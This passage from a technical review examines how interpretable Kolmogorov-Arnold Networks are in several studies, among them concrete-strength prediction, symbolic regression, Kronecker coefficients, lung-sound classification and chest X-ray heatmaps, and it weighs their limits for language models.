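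A reader can interpret part of a network with several layers of splines by following one feature through it. For one mix of concrete, S2KAN predicted that strength would increase by 24.7 megapascals between day 3 and day 365, and a single hidden sum accounted for 14.2 megapascals of this increase. The path through that sum combines a straight line in the logarithm of age with two wave terms, but its contribution rises throughout this period, at a slowing rate. Someone who looked only at the wave terms might think that concrete gets stronger and weaker in cycles.

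This kind of tracing can also reveal faults that don't show up in a model's accuracy. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, but the ordinary KAN predicted a decline in strength of more than one megapascal for 63.5% of 181 recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. The ordinary KAN nevertheless had slightly lower test error.

Problems with a known formula are a stricter test. For $\sin(x)/x$, Bagrow and Bongard used networks that can also multiply. The ordinary KAN was accurate, but no short formula matched any of its active curves, while S2KAN recovered the sine and the reciprocal. When Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$ from S2KAN's list of functions, its spline learned $1/x$ almost exactly in three of five runs, whereas the ordinary KAN's splines never learned it that closely.

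Another test used ten other known formulas, with three network shapes for each. The ordinary KAN's typical error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 cases, compared with 23 for S2KAN. S2KAN's penalty on complexity can therefore reduce accuracy even when a short formula exists.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, keep the ordinary splines and change how the program replaces them. The usual method matches each spline separately. Several functions may fit a spline about equally well, as a sine and a hyperbolic tangent both fitted the heart model's age curve, and a small mismatch in one layer can cause a large error in the next. Their method tests each replacement inside the network:

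1. Pick the most important remaining spline.
2. Put one of 25 candidate functions in its place and briefly retrain the whole network.
3. Record the error on held-out data, restore the network and try the next candidate.
4. Keep the function with the lowest error, then move on to the next spline.

With 100 training steps per candidate, each spline takes 2,500 steps, which is expensive for a large network.

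Sovrano and colleagues tried both methods on ten physics formulas, varying the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. When both methods started from the same kind of spline network, testing in context gave a lower median error on nine of the ten formulas. The reduction was more than 85% on six formulas but less than 10% on two. One of the largest improvements was for friction, a coefficient times a force, where the median squared error fell from 9.49 to 0.03.

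The results also varied less across random starts. For kinetic energy, the mean squared error over three starts was 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210 when the program matched splines separately, and 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.39 when it matched them in context. But Sovrano and colleagues measured prediction error, not how often each method recovered the true formula, and runs with low errors can still produce different formulas.

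### One good feature and one spline

Sometimes a better feature makes the extra layers unnecessary. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* gives an example from pure mathematics. The symmetric group consists of all ways to rearrange $n$ objects. Its building blocks, the irreducible representations, correspond to partitions, the ways of writing $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers. A Kronecker coefficient counts how often one irreducible representation appears in the product of two others. Deciding whether this coefficient is zero is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist.

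The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a coefficient is zero, given its three partitions. For $n = 12$, a KAN with two layers of splines reached an accuracy of 83%. After pruning, it used only one hidden sum. A KAN with three layers reached 89%.

A single spline did about as well as the two-layer KAN when its input was the total of the three partitions' b-loadings. The b-loadings are the entries of the leading eigenvector of a table of differences between all pairs of partitions, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The learned spline is nearly a straight line that crosses zero close to the average total, so the rule is to predict a nonzero coefficient if the total is below average. Logistic regression on the same feature is right about 83% of the time, and no classifier that uses only this feature can do much better than 85%.

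This rule is short enough to check by hand. For $n = 6$, the partition with the single part 6 has a loading of 100, and the average total over all triples is about 112. Three copies of this partition total 300, so the rule predicts zero. The true coefficient is 1, because the partition corresponds to the trivial representation, whose product with itself is itself.

The spline is simple because most of the computation needed for the prediction is in the feature itself, which mathematicians had found before this KAN was trained. The feature leaves out a lot of information, since transformers given the full partitions are more than 99% accurate. In some cases, though, the loading alone is enough to determine whether a coefficient is zero. For $n = 20$, every coefficient with a total loading below about 43.74 is nonzero, which covers 31.8% of all triples.

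### Splines on another network's features

A curve that depends on the b-loading has a clear meaning because the b-loading is exactly defined, but the hidden features of a neural network usually have no exact definition. In *Investigation into respiratory sound classification for an imbalanced data set*, Nithinkumar and Anand (2026) use a recurrent network to turn measurements of a lung recording into 128 numbers, then pass these through a KAN to predict the disease. They argue that doctors can look at each spline to see how an input contributes to each diagnosis.

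Each of the 128 numbers that the first network passes to the KAN can mix all the original measurements. A plot might show that the score rises with hidden feature 57, but a doctor can't interpret that unless someone has worked out what feature 57 responds to. Also, 4,096 curves connect these numbers to the KAN's 32 hidden sums, and those curves don't lead directly to a diagnosis. If the first network instead estimated signs that doctors know, such as wheezes and crackles, doctors could read a single layer of splines on those estimates, though someone would still have to check that the estimates were right.

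Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *KANEx*, use splines on hidden features but explain the predictions with heatmaps, so no one has to read the curves. They replace the final layers of two image networks with a KAN and train it to find diseases in chest X-rays. To make each heatmap, they run the KAN on the hidden features at each location of the image and color the location by the resulting logit, with negative values set to zero.

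Shailya and colleagues compared the heatmaps with boxes marking the disease, using a score that is 1 for a perfect overlap. For one of the image networks, a standard gradient-based method scored 0.066 with the original final layers, and the new heatmaps scored between 0.077 and 0.079. All these scores are very low. The method doesn't need splines, because an ordinary final layer can be run at each location in the same way. They did not include that comparison, so the improvement may come from the way they draw the heatmap rather than from the splines.

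The system also uses a language model to write a report from the X-ray, the heatmap and the diagnosis. This language model has no spline layers and is not given the curves, so a better report is not evidence that splines make language models easier to interpret.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated the advantages of KANs on small scientific problems, but language models are much larger. The part of a transformer block that expands 4,096 hidden features to 16,384 and back has about 134 million connections. Replacing the weight on each connection with a cubic spline of five intervals would create 134 million curves and increase the number of parameters about eightfold. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs can usually be much narrower than ordinary networks, but neither they nor the other researchers in this section tested this on a language model. Even in a narrower model, most of the curves would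 take hidden features as inputs, so researchers would have to find out what those features mean before they could interpret the curves.
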